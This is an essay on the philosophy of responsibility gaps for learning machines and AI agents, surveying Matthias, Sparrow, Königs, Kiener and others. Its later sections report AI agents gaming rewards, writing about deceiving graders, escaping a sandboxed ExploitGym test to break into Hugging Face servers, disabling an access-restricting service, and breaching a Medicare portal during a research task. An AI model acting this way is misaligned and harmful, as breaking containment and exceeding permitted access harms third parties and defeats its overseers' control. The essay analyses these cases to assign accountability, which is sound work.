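Matthias begins with ordinary machines. If someone burns down their house with a candle, they are responsible, because everyone knows what a burning candle does. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to explode. For more complicated machines, responsibility depends on the operating manual. The operator accepts responsibility for what the machine does when it works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't. Matthias uses "operator" to mean whoever runs the machine, whether a business like the furniture shop or an ordinary user.

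He thinks this division breaks down when machines learn. His argument has four steps:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could choose between different courses of action.
2. An operating manual passes control of an ordinary machine from its maker to its operator, because it tells the operator what the machine will do.
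3. A machine that learns can change its own rules while it is in use, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control what it does in a particular situation.
4. Therefore neither of them is responsible for what it does in that situation.

Matthias adds that society will not give up such machines, because tasks like traffic control and automated medical diagnosis are too complicated for programs that don't learn. He therefore expects the gap to widen.

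One of his examples is an office tower whose elevators learn from the traffic in the building. If one floor hosts a conference for a week, idle elevators should wait there until it ends. The system learns this by trial and error, so it is bound to make mistakes. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The executive misses a meeting, and someone loses a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach the optimum, but it could not have predicted this wait.

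Another example is AIBO, a robot dog that Sony began selling in 1999. Matthias imagines an advanced version that can improve how it walks. It discovers that galloping saves battery power, gallops around the apartment, and runs into a small child, hurting the child. Neither the manufacturer nor the parents told it to gallop.

Matthias thinks some accidents without a culprit are not responsibility gaps. Suppose a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm. Radio signals take twenty minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is responsible and society bears the loss, which Matthias finds acceptable. But he never fully explains why the robot dog is different from the sandstorm, and much of the later debate is about what he left out.

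### How programmers lose control

Matthias supports his third step with a short history of programming. A traditional programmer writes every instruction, can inspect the program at any moment, and can correct any line, so every error is the programmer's.

The programmer then loses control in stages. In an expert system, which draws conclusions from a store of facts and rules, the programmer no longer decides the order in which the program does things, but can still read and correct the rules. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large table of numbers, the weights, instead of readable rules, and the only way to find out what it will do is to give it test cases and watch. Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, can continue after the system has entered service, so earlier test results may no longer hold. In genetic programming, simulated evolution writes the program.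 Finally, an autonomous agent acts where its maker cannot see it, and the maker may not learn of a fault until long afterwards. Matthias says that the programmer has turned from a "coder" into a "creator of software organisms", and that part of the lost control passes to the environment in which the machine learns.

The furniture shop's agent fits only some of this history. It runs on a neural network and acts out of the model company's sight. But language models usually learn only during training, and their weights then stay the same until the company releases an update. The agent may keep notes on earlier conversations and adapt to what a customer writes, but the company can still test the model that customers will use. The makers of the robot dog could not test a gait that the dog had not yet developed. Step 3 therefore applies less strongly to the shop's agent. Its designer cannot work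 out how it will behave by reading the weights, but its behavior does not drift day by day as it would if the model kept learning.

### Sparrow's killer robots

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) makes a similar argument about weapons and draws a more drastic conclusion. He imagines an aircraft controlled by an AI system that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. Its sensors are working and its orders are sound. It has a reason for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, but the reason doesn't justify it. A human pilot who did the same would face war crimes charges.

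Sparrow considers the programmers, the commanding officer and the machine itself, and concludes that none of them can fairly be held responsible. If the programmers warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, the army took on that risk. And the more a system learns from experience, the less its choices reflect its programming, so blaming the programmers would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. An officer who orders artillery fire is responsible for shells that land off target, and Sparrow accepts the same reasoning for existing weapons. But if a weapon really chooses its own targets, he thinks it unfair to punish the officer for a choice that the officer's orders did not determine. Punishing the machine makes sense only if it can suffer, and in such a way that people would feel they had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent.

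He then adds a premise about war that Matthias does not need. To fight justly, an army must ensure that somebody can be held responsible for each death it causes, because otherwise it treats its enemies like vermin. He concludes that it is wrong to use a sufficiently autonomous weapon, since nobody can be responsible for what it does.

Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but too young to be responsible themselves. The comparison may count against him, because courts have punished commanders for using child soldiers at all, and a commander seems no less to blame for a massacre when children carry it out.

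Sparrow's use of the word "autonomy" also raises a problem. He says that nobody else is responsible for what a fully autonomous agent does because it acts on ends that it has in some sense chosen. This is close to what Kant meant by autonomy. A system with limited autonomy has not chosen its ends, so this reason for excusing the people around it does not apply. Sparrow also thinks that people can cease to be responsible for a machine's actions well before it is fully autonomous, but he bases this mainly on their inability to predict or determine its choices, which is Matthias's argument.

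Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, object to comparing the weapon with a human pilot. They say that if the weapon is not a moral agent, it is more like a young child, and when a young child does harm, nobody thinks there is blame left to assign. This is a fair point about the machine, but it does not address Sparrow's premise about war, which concerns what one group of people owes another.

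### Must the maker foresee the particular act?

Matthias treats moral responsibility and liability together, but his argument is weaker for liability. *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (Johnson, 2014) describes two groups of critics who reject Matthias's first step. Santoro and colleagues point out that people are often responsible for things they could not control, and strict liability is the obvious example. Nagenborg and colleagues say that answering for dangerous products is part of being an engineer. But strict liability does not require moral fault, so a defender of Matthias can still claim that nobody is morally to blame.

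His second step is also open to doubt. A manual can describe what a machine will do, but it can also warn of what the machine might do, for example by telling people to keep a robot dog away from small children. Matthias partly accepts this in a footnote, where he says a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning elevators without properly advertising their dangers. He calls this "a different point", but it is hard to see why, since one would look for the manufacturer's responsibility in its decisions about whether to sell the elevators and what to tell buyers.

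The argument depends mostly on its third step. Anyone could have predicted that the elevator would sometimes keep people waiting, though not that it would strand this executive on this morning. If general foresight is enough for blame, then being unable to predict the particular act is no excuse.

In another footnote, Matthias grants that makers can predict a learning machine's behavior statistically, for example, that 97% of elevators operate within 1% of their best possible performance. But he says a statistic is no guarantee against errors, and so it is "not a useful answer to the responsibility question".

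This argument is too quick, because people rarely have guarantees about anything. A doctor who prescribes a drug may know that it will harm a few patients without knowing which ones. If the doctor prescribes it for a trivial complaint and a patient dies, it is no excuse that the death was only statistically predictable. If a manufacturer installs 10,000 elevators, Matthias's figures imply that about 300 will perform more than 1% below the optimum. The manufacturer cannot name them, but it can ask how bad the worst of them will be. The 97% figure does not measure that. A more useful statistic would be how often somebody waits for more than half an hour, and a manufacturer that never measured this would bear some responsibility.

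Johannes Himmelreich makes a similar argument about Sparrow's officer. As Oimann and Tollon summarize it in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), even if the commander does not control the harm an autonomous weapon does, the commander still controls the *risk* of that harm, and this is enough for responsibility.

The best reply is that people who control a risk are responsible for taking it, but not always to blame for the result. If the risk was small and worth taking, the commander did nothing wrong, even if a surrendering soldier died. Statistical foresight therefore defeats Matthias's argument wherever someone took an unreasonable risk, but not where everyone acted reasonably.

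### Control through limits

People can control a machine without predicting what it will do. The makers of the robot dog could let it invent any gait and still cap its speed so that an unexpected gallop would not hurt a child. The elevator could have a rule that no call waits longer than five minutes, whatever the system learns. Such rules let the designer exclude many behaviors in advance. Matthias's examples are convincing partly because he leaves out these simple precautions.

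Another of Matthias's examples illustrates the point. It is a system that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images, for use in places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also meant more false alarms. Matthias concludes that they did their best and so are not responsible for the false alarms. But they controlled which kind of mistake the system would tend to make, and a patient who was treated needlessly could reasonably ask them to justify that choice, though they might have a good justification.

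Matthias argues that human supervision is impossible for many machines. No one could follow a group of sixteen elevators in a ninety-floor building as fast as the software runs them. An AIhub article also lists speed among the causes of an "accountability vacuum", along with the number of people who contribute to an outcome and the lack of laws that fit. Speed is a reason to set limits beforehand instead of relying on someone to step in, but it doesn't show that people have no control.

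Still, limits work only if the system cannot cross them. An engineer can cap the speed of a motor, and the furniture shop can withhold the power to issue large refunds. Telling a language model not to give bad safety advice is different, because the model has to judge which advice is bad, and it misjudged this in the bunk bed case. Sending safety questions to staff works only if something reliably recognizes them, and a message about a wobble and a spare bolt may not look like a safety question. The more freely the agent can converse, the more its designer and operator depend on testing, which provides the statistical knowledge that Matthias dismissed.

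### When everybody took care

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, defines a responsibility gap as a situation in which an autonomous system's autonomy makes it unjust to blame anyone for what the system did. He then describes an engineer who builds a self-driving vehicle alone and sends it out without trying to find or reduce the risks. The vehicle injures bystanders. The engineer could not predict what it would do, but is obviously to blame. This is even more true of an engineer who knew the risk was high or wanted people to get hurt.

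Responsibility gaps can therefore arise only where nobody was careless or malicious, and Königs argues that this leaves those who believe in them with two options. They could say that a system's autonomy excuses even carelessness, which is implausible. Otherwise they must describe conduct that is blameless when it leads an autonomous system to do harm, but would be blameworthy if it led a conventional machine to do the same harm. He thinks nobody has described such conduct.

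Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* (2025), replies that Königs asks the impossible of engineers, since nobody can foresee and limit what a truly autonomous agent does. A harmful act by such an agent would be the agent's own decision, not a malfunction that could count as evidence of somebody's negligence. But Champagne also says that only autonomy in a strict sense, resembling free will, creates responsibility gaps, and that a robot was not truly autonomous if a maker had some input into the particular deed. By that standard, the shop's agent, whose makers trained it and whose owner instructed it, would create no gap.

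A more modest answer to Königs is that learning does not excuse conduct that would otherwise be blameworthy, but it does mean that some harms that would once have been traced to someone's mistake no longer can be. When a traditional program fails, somebody usually made a mistake in writing or checking it, as Matthias noticed. A neural network can fail even when everyone has followed the best methods there are. This change could be large if learning systems take over many tasks.

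But it is not yet clear that such harms leave a gap. Königs reports that Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer count a case as a gap only if it is appropriate to hold somebody responsible but our ordinary practices don't allow us to hold anybody responsible. They deny that AI produces such cases. If someone handled a system carelessly, that person is to blame. Otherwise, one has to explain why the harm calls for blame at all, when a careful driver's unavoidable accident does not.

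Veluwenkamp and Hindriks go further and argue that the concept of a responsibility gap is incoherent. They define a gap as a case in which blame is fitting but no human being can be blamed. They reason that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and that there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible to do it. So fitting blame is always possible, and there can be no gap. They suspect that people see gaps because they overlook that some bad outcomes are accidents. In other cases, people overlook that someone is to blame for an earlier action, like the driver who had no control of the car but was to blame for getting into it drunk.

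Their argument is valid on their definition, but one can understand a gap differently. If a swimming pool ought to have a lifeguard and has none, it makes sense to say that somebody should be on duty and nobody is. Sparrow similarly thinks that armies have a duty to ensure someone can be responsible for every killing in war, and that using autonomous weapons breaches it. On this reading, whether a harm leaves a gap depends on whether there was already a reason to have someone responsible for it. The reason is strong for killing in war and for depriving people of liberty. It is weaker for elevators, where most people would be content if the manufacturer took care and insurance covered the loss.

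### Can people simply decide who is responsible?

Johnson denies that any technology could by its nature leave nobody responsible. She accuses Matthias and Sparrow of imagining that technology develops along a single track towards machines that nobody understands, when funders, regulators, companies and the public all push it in different directions. She argues that a responsibility gap would exist only if people decided both to release machines that nobody can understand or control and to accept that no human being answers for them, and that the first decision does not force the second.

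Since she wrote this, companies have gone a long way towards the first decision by building models whose inner workings they cannot fully explain. Few people have accepted the second, so her distinction has held up well. It supports her claim that accountability is a relationship in which one party owes another an explanation and may face consequences. People can set up such a relationship for any machine.

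Assigning responsibility for what a machine does is easier than assigning it fairly. An army could decide that a certain colonel will answer for everything an autonomous weapon does. This would be an arrangement in Johnson's sense, but Sparrow's objection is that it might punish the colonel for something the colonel could not control. Johnson also allows that gaps in responsibility may occur, provided that everyone understands them as the result of human choices, a view Matthias could accept.

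Daniel Tigard, whose argument Oimann and Tollon describe, starts from the philosopher Peter Strawson's idea that responsibility grows out of attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. He argues that people's ways of holding each other responsible vary and change over time, so they can adapt to AI, and that the lack of one kind of response does not mean that responsibility is missing. But these practices can be mistaken. Oimann and Tollon point out that young children would not become blameworthy if most people began to blame them. Those who agree with Strawson usually answer that a response must also be *fitting*, but then they have to say when it is fitting to blame an engineer, which is likely to bring back questions about control and foresight.

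Oimann and Tollon think the debate has made so little progress because the two camps disagree about responsibility more than about machines. They sorted seven authors by whether each thought that *being* responsible comes first, as a fact about someone's capacities, or that *holding* people responsible does. None of the authors who believed in responsibility gaps put holding first. If responsibility depends on a person's control and knowledge, a machine may take these away, but if it depends on our practices, we can change them.

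### Four gaps instead of one

Blame is only one kind of responsibility, and a system that doesn't make it harder to assign blame might still interfere with the others. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four kinds. The last column applies them to the furniture shop.

| Gap | What is missing | Their example | In the bunk-bed case |
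|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone to blame for wrongdoing | A road crash with an automated car that no individual could predict or prevent | Everyone took reasonable care, and the agent still called the bed safe |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons to one another | A doctor who cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis | The shop's manager cannot tell the family why the agent thought the bolt was a spare |
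| Public accountability | Public officials who can explain their actions to citizens | A government that bases decisions on a private company's AI system | A safety regulator uses a bought-in AI system to dismiss the family's complaint |
| Active responsibility | People who notice and act on their duty to prevent harm | Engineers or managers who see only the technical benefits | Nobody at the shop asks whether an agent should discuss safety |

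Matthias described only the culpability gap, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think he was wrong to trace it to learning alone. A large bureaucracy can leave nobody to blame even if it uses no computers. They also criticize people who think one remedy is enough. Software that explains its decisions might help the doctor, but it would not make the engineers care about safety. A new liability law might get the child's family compensation but not an explanation. They propose designing the machine and the organization around it together for "meaningful human control".

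The table also shows why the deniers have not resolved the whole problem. Königs's argument is about blame. Even if he is right that somebody was careless whenever blame is appropriate, a doctor who relied carefully on a good diagnostic system may still be unable to tell the patient why it flagged a possible cancer, and patients have an interest in knowing.

The gap in active responsibility also differs in that it comes before any harm. It arises when people fail to attend to their duties, which is often blameworthy in itself. When it exists, there may well be no culpability gap afterwards. If the shop's managers never considered the dangers of safety advice, their neglect is a good reason to blame them for the answer about the bolt.

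### The wish to punish, and a reason to welcome some gaps

John Danaher, who defended the comparison between robots and animals, described a further problem in 2016, which he calls a *retribution gap*. People strongly want to see someone punished for harm, but when a robot causes it, there may be no suitable person to punish. The gap is partly psychological, so it could remain even if Matthias's problem were solved. The family might learn that nobody did wrong, receive full compensation, and still want somebody to suffer for it. The danger is that they, or a court under public pressure, will find a scapegoat.

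According to Oimann and Tollon, Steven Kraaijeveld replied that retributive intuitions are a poor guide to who deserves blame, and so cannot justify blaming anyone. If he is right, an unsatisfied wish to punish doesn't show that justice has not been done. Danaher's practical worry remains, since people can act on an unjustified wish to punish.

In a later paper, *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. In some choices, every option wrongs somebody. Suppose a hospital has one ventilator and two patients who will die without it. Whoever decides may carry the guilt for years, even after deciding as well as anyone could. People sometimes deceive themselves that such a choice was easy, or pass it to someone else, who then bears the guilt instead. Handing the choice to a machine might spare everybody that guilt,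 if people accept that nobody is responsible for the result.

In the example, someone still has to tell the machine which factors to count, such as age or the chance of recovery, and that is a tragic choice too. Writing a rule may cause less guilt than choosing between two patients in person, which supports Danaher up to a point. But families will want to dispute the rule, and for that they need someone who will defend it. His argument also covers only cases where every option is bad. The bunk bed was not such a case, because the right answer was to tell the customer not to use it.

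Königs also thinks that gaps would do little damage if they existed, mainly because careless people would still be blameworthy and so would have a reason to take care. Champagne answers that this makes no sense, because a responsibility gap is a problem by definition, as a calamity is. But a definition cannot settle the matter. A gap might be bad in one respect and still be worth having, as a painful operation is, and Danaher's argument requires no more than that. Champagne's better argument is that blame encourages people to choose well, so losing the ability to assign it is a loss. The size of that loss depends on how many harms still result from someone's carelessness.

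### Control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks propose talking about missing control instead of missing responsibility. They say an agent has a *control gap* if its actual control over its actions falls short of the moral control it should have, or should at least imitate. Moral control is the ability to recognize moral reasons and act on them. A drunk driver has a control gap, but a sober driver dazzled by the sun through no fault of their own does not, even if the accident is just as bad.

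A machine can avoid a control gap without understanding moral reasons if it behaves sufficiently like something that does understand them, which means keeping the risk to other people at an acceptable level. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think this level may be stricter for machines than for humans, because people forgive some weaknesses of human nature but need not forgive them in a product. They assign the duty to close the gap to "enablers", those who create the machine and govern its use, and suggest several ways to do it, including safety engineering and social control.

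This has a clear advantage over looking for someone to blame, because people can find a control gap before anybody gets hurt. The furniture shop's agent had one on the day it went online if it would call a bed safe without being able to see it. The model company and the shop are both enablers, so either could have noticed the problem. If they should have noticed it and did not, they are indirectly to blame for the broken arm.

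However, the proposal leaves open the hard question of what counts as an "acceptable level". Someone has to decide how many dangerous answers in a million are too many, and an agent that stays below the limit will still hurt people occasionally. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say those harms, like the ones a sober driver causes, are accidents for which nobody is to blame.

*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes a related revision. It calls the existing concept defective and replaces it with two others, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". The first name suggests a problem that is easy to confuse with Matthias's. Somebody may be to blame for an accident, but incomplete records or an opaque model can make it very hard to find out who. Better logs would help with this problem, but they would not identify a culprit if everyone had been careful.

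### Too many people

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci list the many parties that may influence what one automated car does: the driver, the manufacturer, a company that supplied its digital systems, another that trained the learning software, other drivers whose journeys provided data, and the agencies that set standards and license drivers. Each person's contribution to a bad outcome may be too small to deserve much blame, even when the outcome is serious. Political theorists have long called this the *problem of many hands*.

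*Uncovering the gap* (Llorca Albareda, 2025) argues that the supposed new responsibility gap is just one of two old problems. If we look for responsible individuals, we meet the problem of many hands. Otherwise, we have to ask whether a group or an organization can itself be responsible, which philosophers already debate about companies and states.

This seems right about most real accidents, including the bunk bed, but it is less clear that it covers every case. One careful person might design, own and run a learning robot that injures a neighbor in a way no reasonable test would have revealed. Only one person is involved, so the number of contributors can't explain anything puzzling about the case. The injury may simply be an accident, but then the reason for denying a responsibility gap is the one Köhler and his colleagues gave.

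In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener reverses the problem of many hands. He thinks that harm by AI leaves many people responsible rather than nobody. He starts from Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be appalling if the driver shrugged and said that it had nothing to do with him. Kiener concludes that the driver is *strictly answerable*, meaning that he owes the child's family an account even if all he can say is that he was careful and could not stop in time. A person is strictly answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind.

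He defends this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. When people fail to do what they have reason to do, even if the failure was justified, the reason remains as a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who could not take the children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologize. The lorry driver had a reason not to hit anyone, and after the accident the next best thing includes answering to the family.

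Kiener then applies this to an automated car. Carol wrote software that speeds up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fitted tires that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. The car accelerates in fog, skids and crashes. Either factor alone would have been harmless, and neither person was at fault. On Kiener's account, both are answerable for the whole crash, because responsibility does not shrink when more people share it. Testers, regulators and safety consultants may be answerable as well.

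Matthias could accept all of this. He denies that anyone is to blame for the injury the galloping robot dog caused, and Kiener says that many people owe the injured child's family an answer. Both could be right, since the lorry driver is also blameless and still owes an answer. Kiener responds that, once people reliably answer for harm, it is hard to see what purpose further blame serves, except where the answers reveal a fault. Sparrow would probably disagree about war crimes, and the family might disagree too if they received two hundred answers that all amounted to "I did my best".

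Kiener admits that an abundance of responsibility creates its own difficulty, because calling everyone to account is impossible in practice and picking out a few is arbitrary. He may be exaggerating the arbitrariness, since he himself suggests that people who contributed more have a stronger duty to answer and that it may be right to approach them first. The family could fairly begin with the shop, which put the agent in front of them.

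### Taking responsibility by choice

Another way to avoid assigning responsibility arbitrarily is for someone to accept it voluntarily. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens answer Sparrow by proposing "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Because the person agrees freely, Sparrow's objection that it would be unfair to punish the officer is much weaker. Kiener and the philosopher David Enoch have argued more generally that people can make themselves responsible for something simply by declaring that they are. In Enoch's view, the lorry driver is not responsible immediately after the accident, but he can and should take responsibility.

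The main objection is that saying "I am responsible" does not make it so. A stranger who walked into the furniture shop and claimed responsibility for the broken arm would change nothing. Kiener now thinks that strict answerability solves this. The people who can take responsibility already have some, because they contributed to the harm and had a duty to guard against it. Someone who steps forward builds on that responsibility by giving others permission to call on them first, so nobody can complain of being picked at random.

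Accepting responsibility in advance works better for some kinds of responsibility than for others. People can commit themselves to explain, apologize and pay. It is doubtful that they can make themselves blameworthy, because blame is for having done wrong, and a general who signs a form accepting responsibility for a bombing has not carried it out by signing. Such a commitment might satisfy Sparrow's premise if the premise requires only that someone of standing take the decision seriously enough to stake a career on it, but it may not if the premise requires someone who deserves punishment for the killing.

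Champagne argues in the 2025 paper that pressure on developers has to come before release, since afterwards they can deny any link with what the robot did, and that companies will put safety first only if they publicly accept real consequences. Someone who accepts responsibility beforehand can still demand more tests or refuse to release the system, whereas an apology after an accident comes too late to prevent it. The person who signs therefore needs authority over the system. If the furniture shop asked a junior employee to accept responsibility for everything its agent said, without the power to change its instructions or switch it off, the employee would be a scapegoat and nobody would have more control over the agent.

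## When are the designers responsible?

Designers can demand more tests or hold a system back before anyone else has used it, so they are obvious people to question when it does harm. The Next Web's *AI agents are breaking into companies on their own* makes the basic argument against them, which is that someone decided to set a goal and put a system to work on it, and that decision was human however much automation came between it and the harm.

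This shows only that people were involved, which Matthias could accept. A better version of the argument is that a designer who sets a goal and limits settles which behavior is allowed, even without choosing any particular act. Suppose a company gives its purchasing manager a budget and a list of approved suppliers, and the manager buys ugly chairs from one of them, within the budget. The company can complain about the manager's taste, but it can't say it had no part in the purchase. If an AI system does the buying, there is no manager to complain about, so the company can question only the budget and the supplier list.

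The company could check every supplier on its list, but nobody can check everything a language model might do within its limits. So designers have to answer for what their system does inside the limits they set, but whether they are to blame depends on how carefully they chose the goal and the limits.

### What designers decide

Designers control a model mainly through its objective, training data and tools. The objective is whatever training rewards. If people rate a model's replies and prefer the reassuring ones, the model will learn to reassure, and some of the reassurance will be false. A model trained on thousands of assembly guides and few accident reports may treat a bolt left over after assembly as normal. Tools determine how much damage a mistake can do, because a model that can only write text cannot delete a database.

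Sometimes two companies make these decisions. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) distinguishes the companies that provide models from those that build agents on them. If a software firm had built the furniture shop's agent and sold it to the shop, that firm would have chosen the agent's tools and would be a designer alongside the model company.

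Tests, warnings and monitoring have more to do with knowledge. The designer learns from tests what the system tends to do. Warnings pass that knowledge on to operators and users, along with some of the responsibility, provided that they can act on the warnings. A shop can do little with "this model may make mistakes", but if it is warned that "this model often judges products safe without enough information", it can send such questions to staff. Monitoring after release lets the designer find what the tests missed and step in.

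A designer therefore decides how much it will know, but testing less doesn't excuse it. A model company that never tested its model on questions about product safety can't use its ignorance as an excuse, just as John at the gym couldn't if he had thrown away the staff booklet.

### The Volkswagen software

In 2015 American regulators discovered that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with a *defeat device*, software that detected emissions tests. It turned the emissions controls on for the test and off for ordinary driving, when emissions rose to as much as 40 times the legal limit.

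Johnson and Verdicchio use this case to separate two kinds of agency. The software had *causal agency*, because it helped cause the fraud. Only people had *intentional agency*, the capacity to act on intentions. Nobody proposed to hold the software responsible, and the dispute was about what the engineers and the top managers had intended. On one account, the engineers realized that their engines could not meet the standard without expensive improvements, were afraid to say so, and added the device on their own. Even then, the managers had set goals that the engineers could not meet all at once, and had created a company where people were afraid to report bad news.

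Johnson and Verdicchio use the term *triadic agency* for the combination of someone who wants a goal achieved, a designer who makes something to achieve it, and the thing itself. All three produce the result, but only the people can be responsible for it.

They then imagine that Volkswagen replaces its engineers with an AI system that writes software. The managers tell it to pass the emissions test without making the car more expensive. It reports success, and regulators later find that it has reinvented the defeat device. This time perhaps nobody meant to cheat. Johnson and Verdicchio therefore look at how people made the AI system. The managers may have asked for a system that would solve problems whether or not the solutions were legal. The engineers who built it may have ignored an instruction to keep it within the law, or never asked whether it would work on anything the law regulates.

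Going back a step always leads to people, but they may not be at fault. If the engineers asked the right questions and tested the system well, the method identifies them as the people who must explain the fraud, but it doesn't show that they deserve blame.

Johnson and Verdicchio also insist that software has intentions only in a metaphorical sense. That has become harder to take for granted. In August 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported that some of its models had written very explicitly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the software that graded them. But the method still works even if such a model does have intentions. A manager who hires a crook and never asks how he gets his results is also at fault, even though the crook has intentions of his own.

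### Intended results, unchosen means and broken limits

When a system does what its designers built it to do, its autonomy hardly affects their responsibility. The engineers who wrote the real defeat device had full control over it and knew what it was for. Designers can also build in a risk without wanting the harm. A company might set a high top speed for its delivery robots because customers like to get their groceries quickly. If a robot then knocks over a pedestrian at that speed, the fact that it chose its own route doesn't excuse the company, which took the risk knowingly.

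The imagined Volkswagen system is different because it reaches its goal by a means that nobody chose. A common form of this is what AI researchers call *reward hacking*, in which a system earns its reward without doing the task as its designers intended. OpenAI describes a training run in which an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent obtained the original, copied it and received the reward. According to OpenAI, reward hacking is a long-standing problem and occurs in all the most advanced language models today. Designers therefore have good reason to expect it, even if they don't foresee the particular form it takes.

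To decide whether that general knowledge is enough for blame, it is useful to ask whether it pointed to a precaution. An engineer who knows only that something may go wrong, which is true of every machine, has nothing specific to do about it. But if she knows that the system may find a way to pass an emissions test without meeting the standard, she has reason to measure emissions on the road as well as in the laboratory. If she doesn't, she is at fault, even if she could never have guessed how the software would pass the test.

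When a person skips a precaution and the very harm it guards against follows, people ordinarily blame them for the harm too. Road tests exist to catch cars that are clean only in the laboratory, so by this standard the engineer is to blame for the fraud as well as for poor testing. Someone who thinks foresight must be specific could object that she is to blame only for the poor testing, since an equally careless engineer whose system happened to work properly did nothing better. The objection has some force, because luck does separate the two engineers. The harder cases are those where the only precaution would have been not to build the system. Blame then depends on whether the system was worth the risk, which is a question more for whoever approved the project than for the engineer.

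Forbidding an act does not by itself excuse the designers when the system does it anyway, because how reliably the system obeys is part of what they made. When an employee defies clear orders, people blame the employee first, but an AI system can't take the blame. The designers' responsibility also depends on the kind of limit they set. If they rely on an instruction to the model where they could have built a barrier, such as a blocked network connection, they are taking a risk, often with other people's property. If they build a barrier well and it fails because of a flaw nobody knew about, they have a real excuse, at least the first time.

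### Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had been using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had deliberately left off the safeguards that restrict such work in its public products, to see the most the models could do. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they escaped through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in to get them. OpenAI described them as "hyperfocused on finding a solution". They ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

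The agents had pursued their goal by a means nobody chose, and had broken a limit to do it. The unknown flaw is not a good excuse, because there had been earlier signs of trouble, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) shows. In May an internal team saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call decided that the test didn't have to stop. On July 5, OpenAI found that agents had taken over a service meant to restrict their outside access. It took the service offline, closed the weaknesses it knew about, and resumed the tests on July 7, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

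The dispute about general and specific foresight matters little here, because OpenAI needed only to expect that its agents would get out again, not to predict that they would attack Hugging Face. The agents had already gotten out before. OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response", though it adds that this is hindsight.

It is less clear which people at OpenAI were to blame. The technical report says the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not see the significance of the agents' communication with one another in early July. So some staff had seen the behavior, but the people with the most power to act on it had not understood it. Individuals in either group may have a decent excuse, but the company's is weaker because it decides who hears about warnings and who can stop a test.

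Training had also made the behavior more likely. OpenAI later found in its records that during one training run, agents had increasingly probed their surroundings for weaknesses, especially when their normal tools didn't work, and had sometimes earned rewards by doing so. The test added pressure too, because no model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some may be impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among them.

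An AI agent that cheats on a task it cannot do, after training that rewarded cheating, resembles the Volkswagen engineers, who may have found a way to appear to meet a standard they could not meet honestly. But engineers can refuse or resign, so they bear some of the blame. The agent bears none, so the blame falls on the people who set the task and the reward.

OpenAI says in its defense that its public products have protections the test lacked. It found that the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT could cut by more than a hundredfold the models' tendency to attack computer systems outside the task. That is good for customers, but it does less to excuse the test, because it means OpenAI had an effective control and chose not to use it. OpenAI had a good reason, since a test with every safeguard running would not have measured what the models could do. But the choice left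 the isolated environment as the main protection for everyone outside, and OpenAI had evidence that its isolation was incomplete.

### The Medicare portal

A few weeks before the Hugging Face breach, another internal OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from documents that the government tabled in parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending. After trying and failing to obtain non-public data from a government health institute, it got into the Medicare portal early on June 19 Australian time and retrieved both public and non-public data. It, too, was running without the usual safeguards of public models.

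This case is in some ways more troubling. The ExploitGym tasks involved attacks, and the agents attacked the wrong target. But a request to research medical spending doesn't suggest breaking in anywhere, and people give agents research tasks like this every day.

It is also harder to say that OpenAI should have foreseen the Medicare breach, since a company would take more precautions with a hacking test than with a question about health statistics. Still, there were earlier signs that harmless tasks could lead to the same behavior. OpenAI describes an agent that was completing a spreadsheet in May, couldn't open some files it needed, and tried to break through its restrictions to reach them. The records of that attempt existed six weeks before the breach. A company that runs agents without safeguards on a huge scale has a strong reason to read such records in time to prevent harm.

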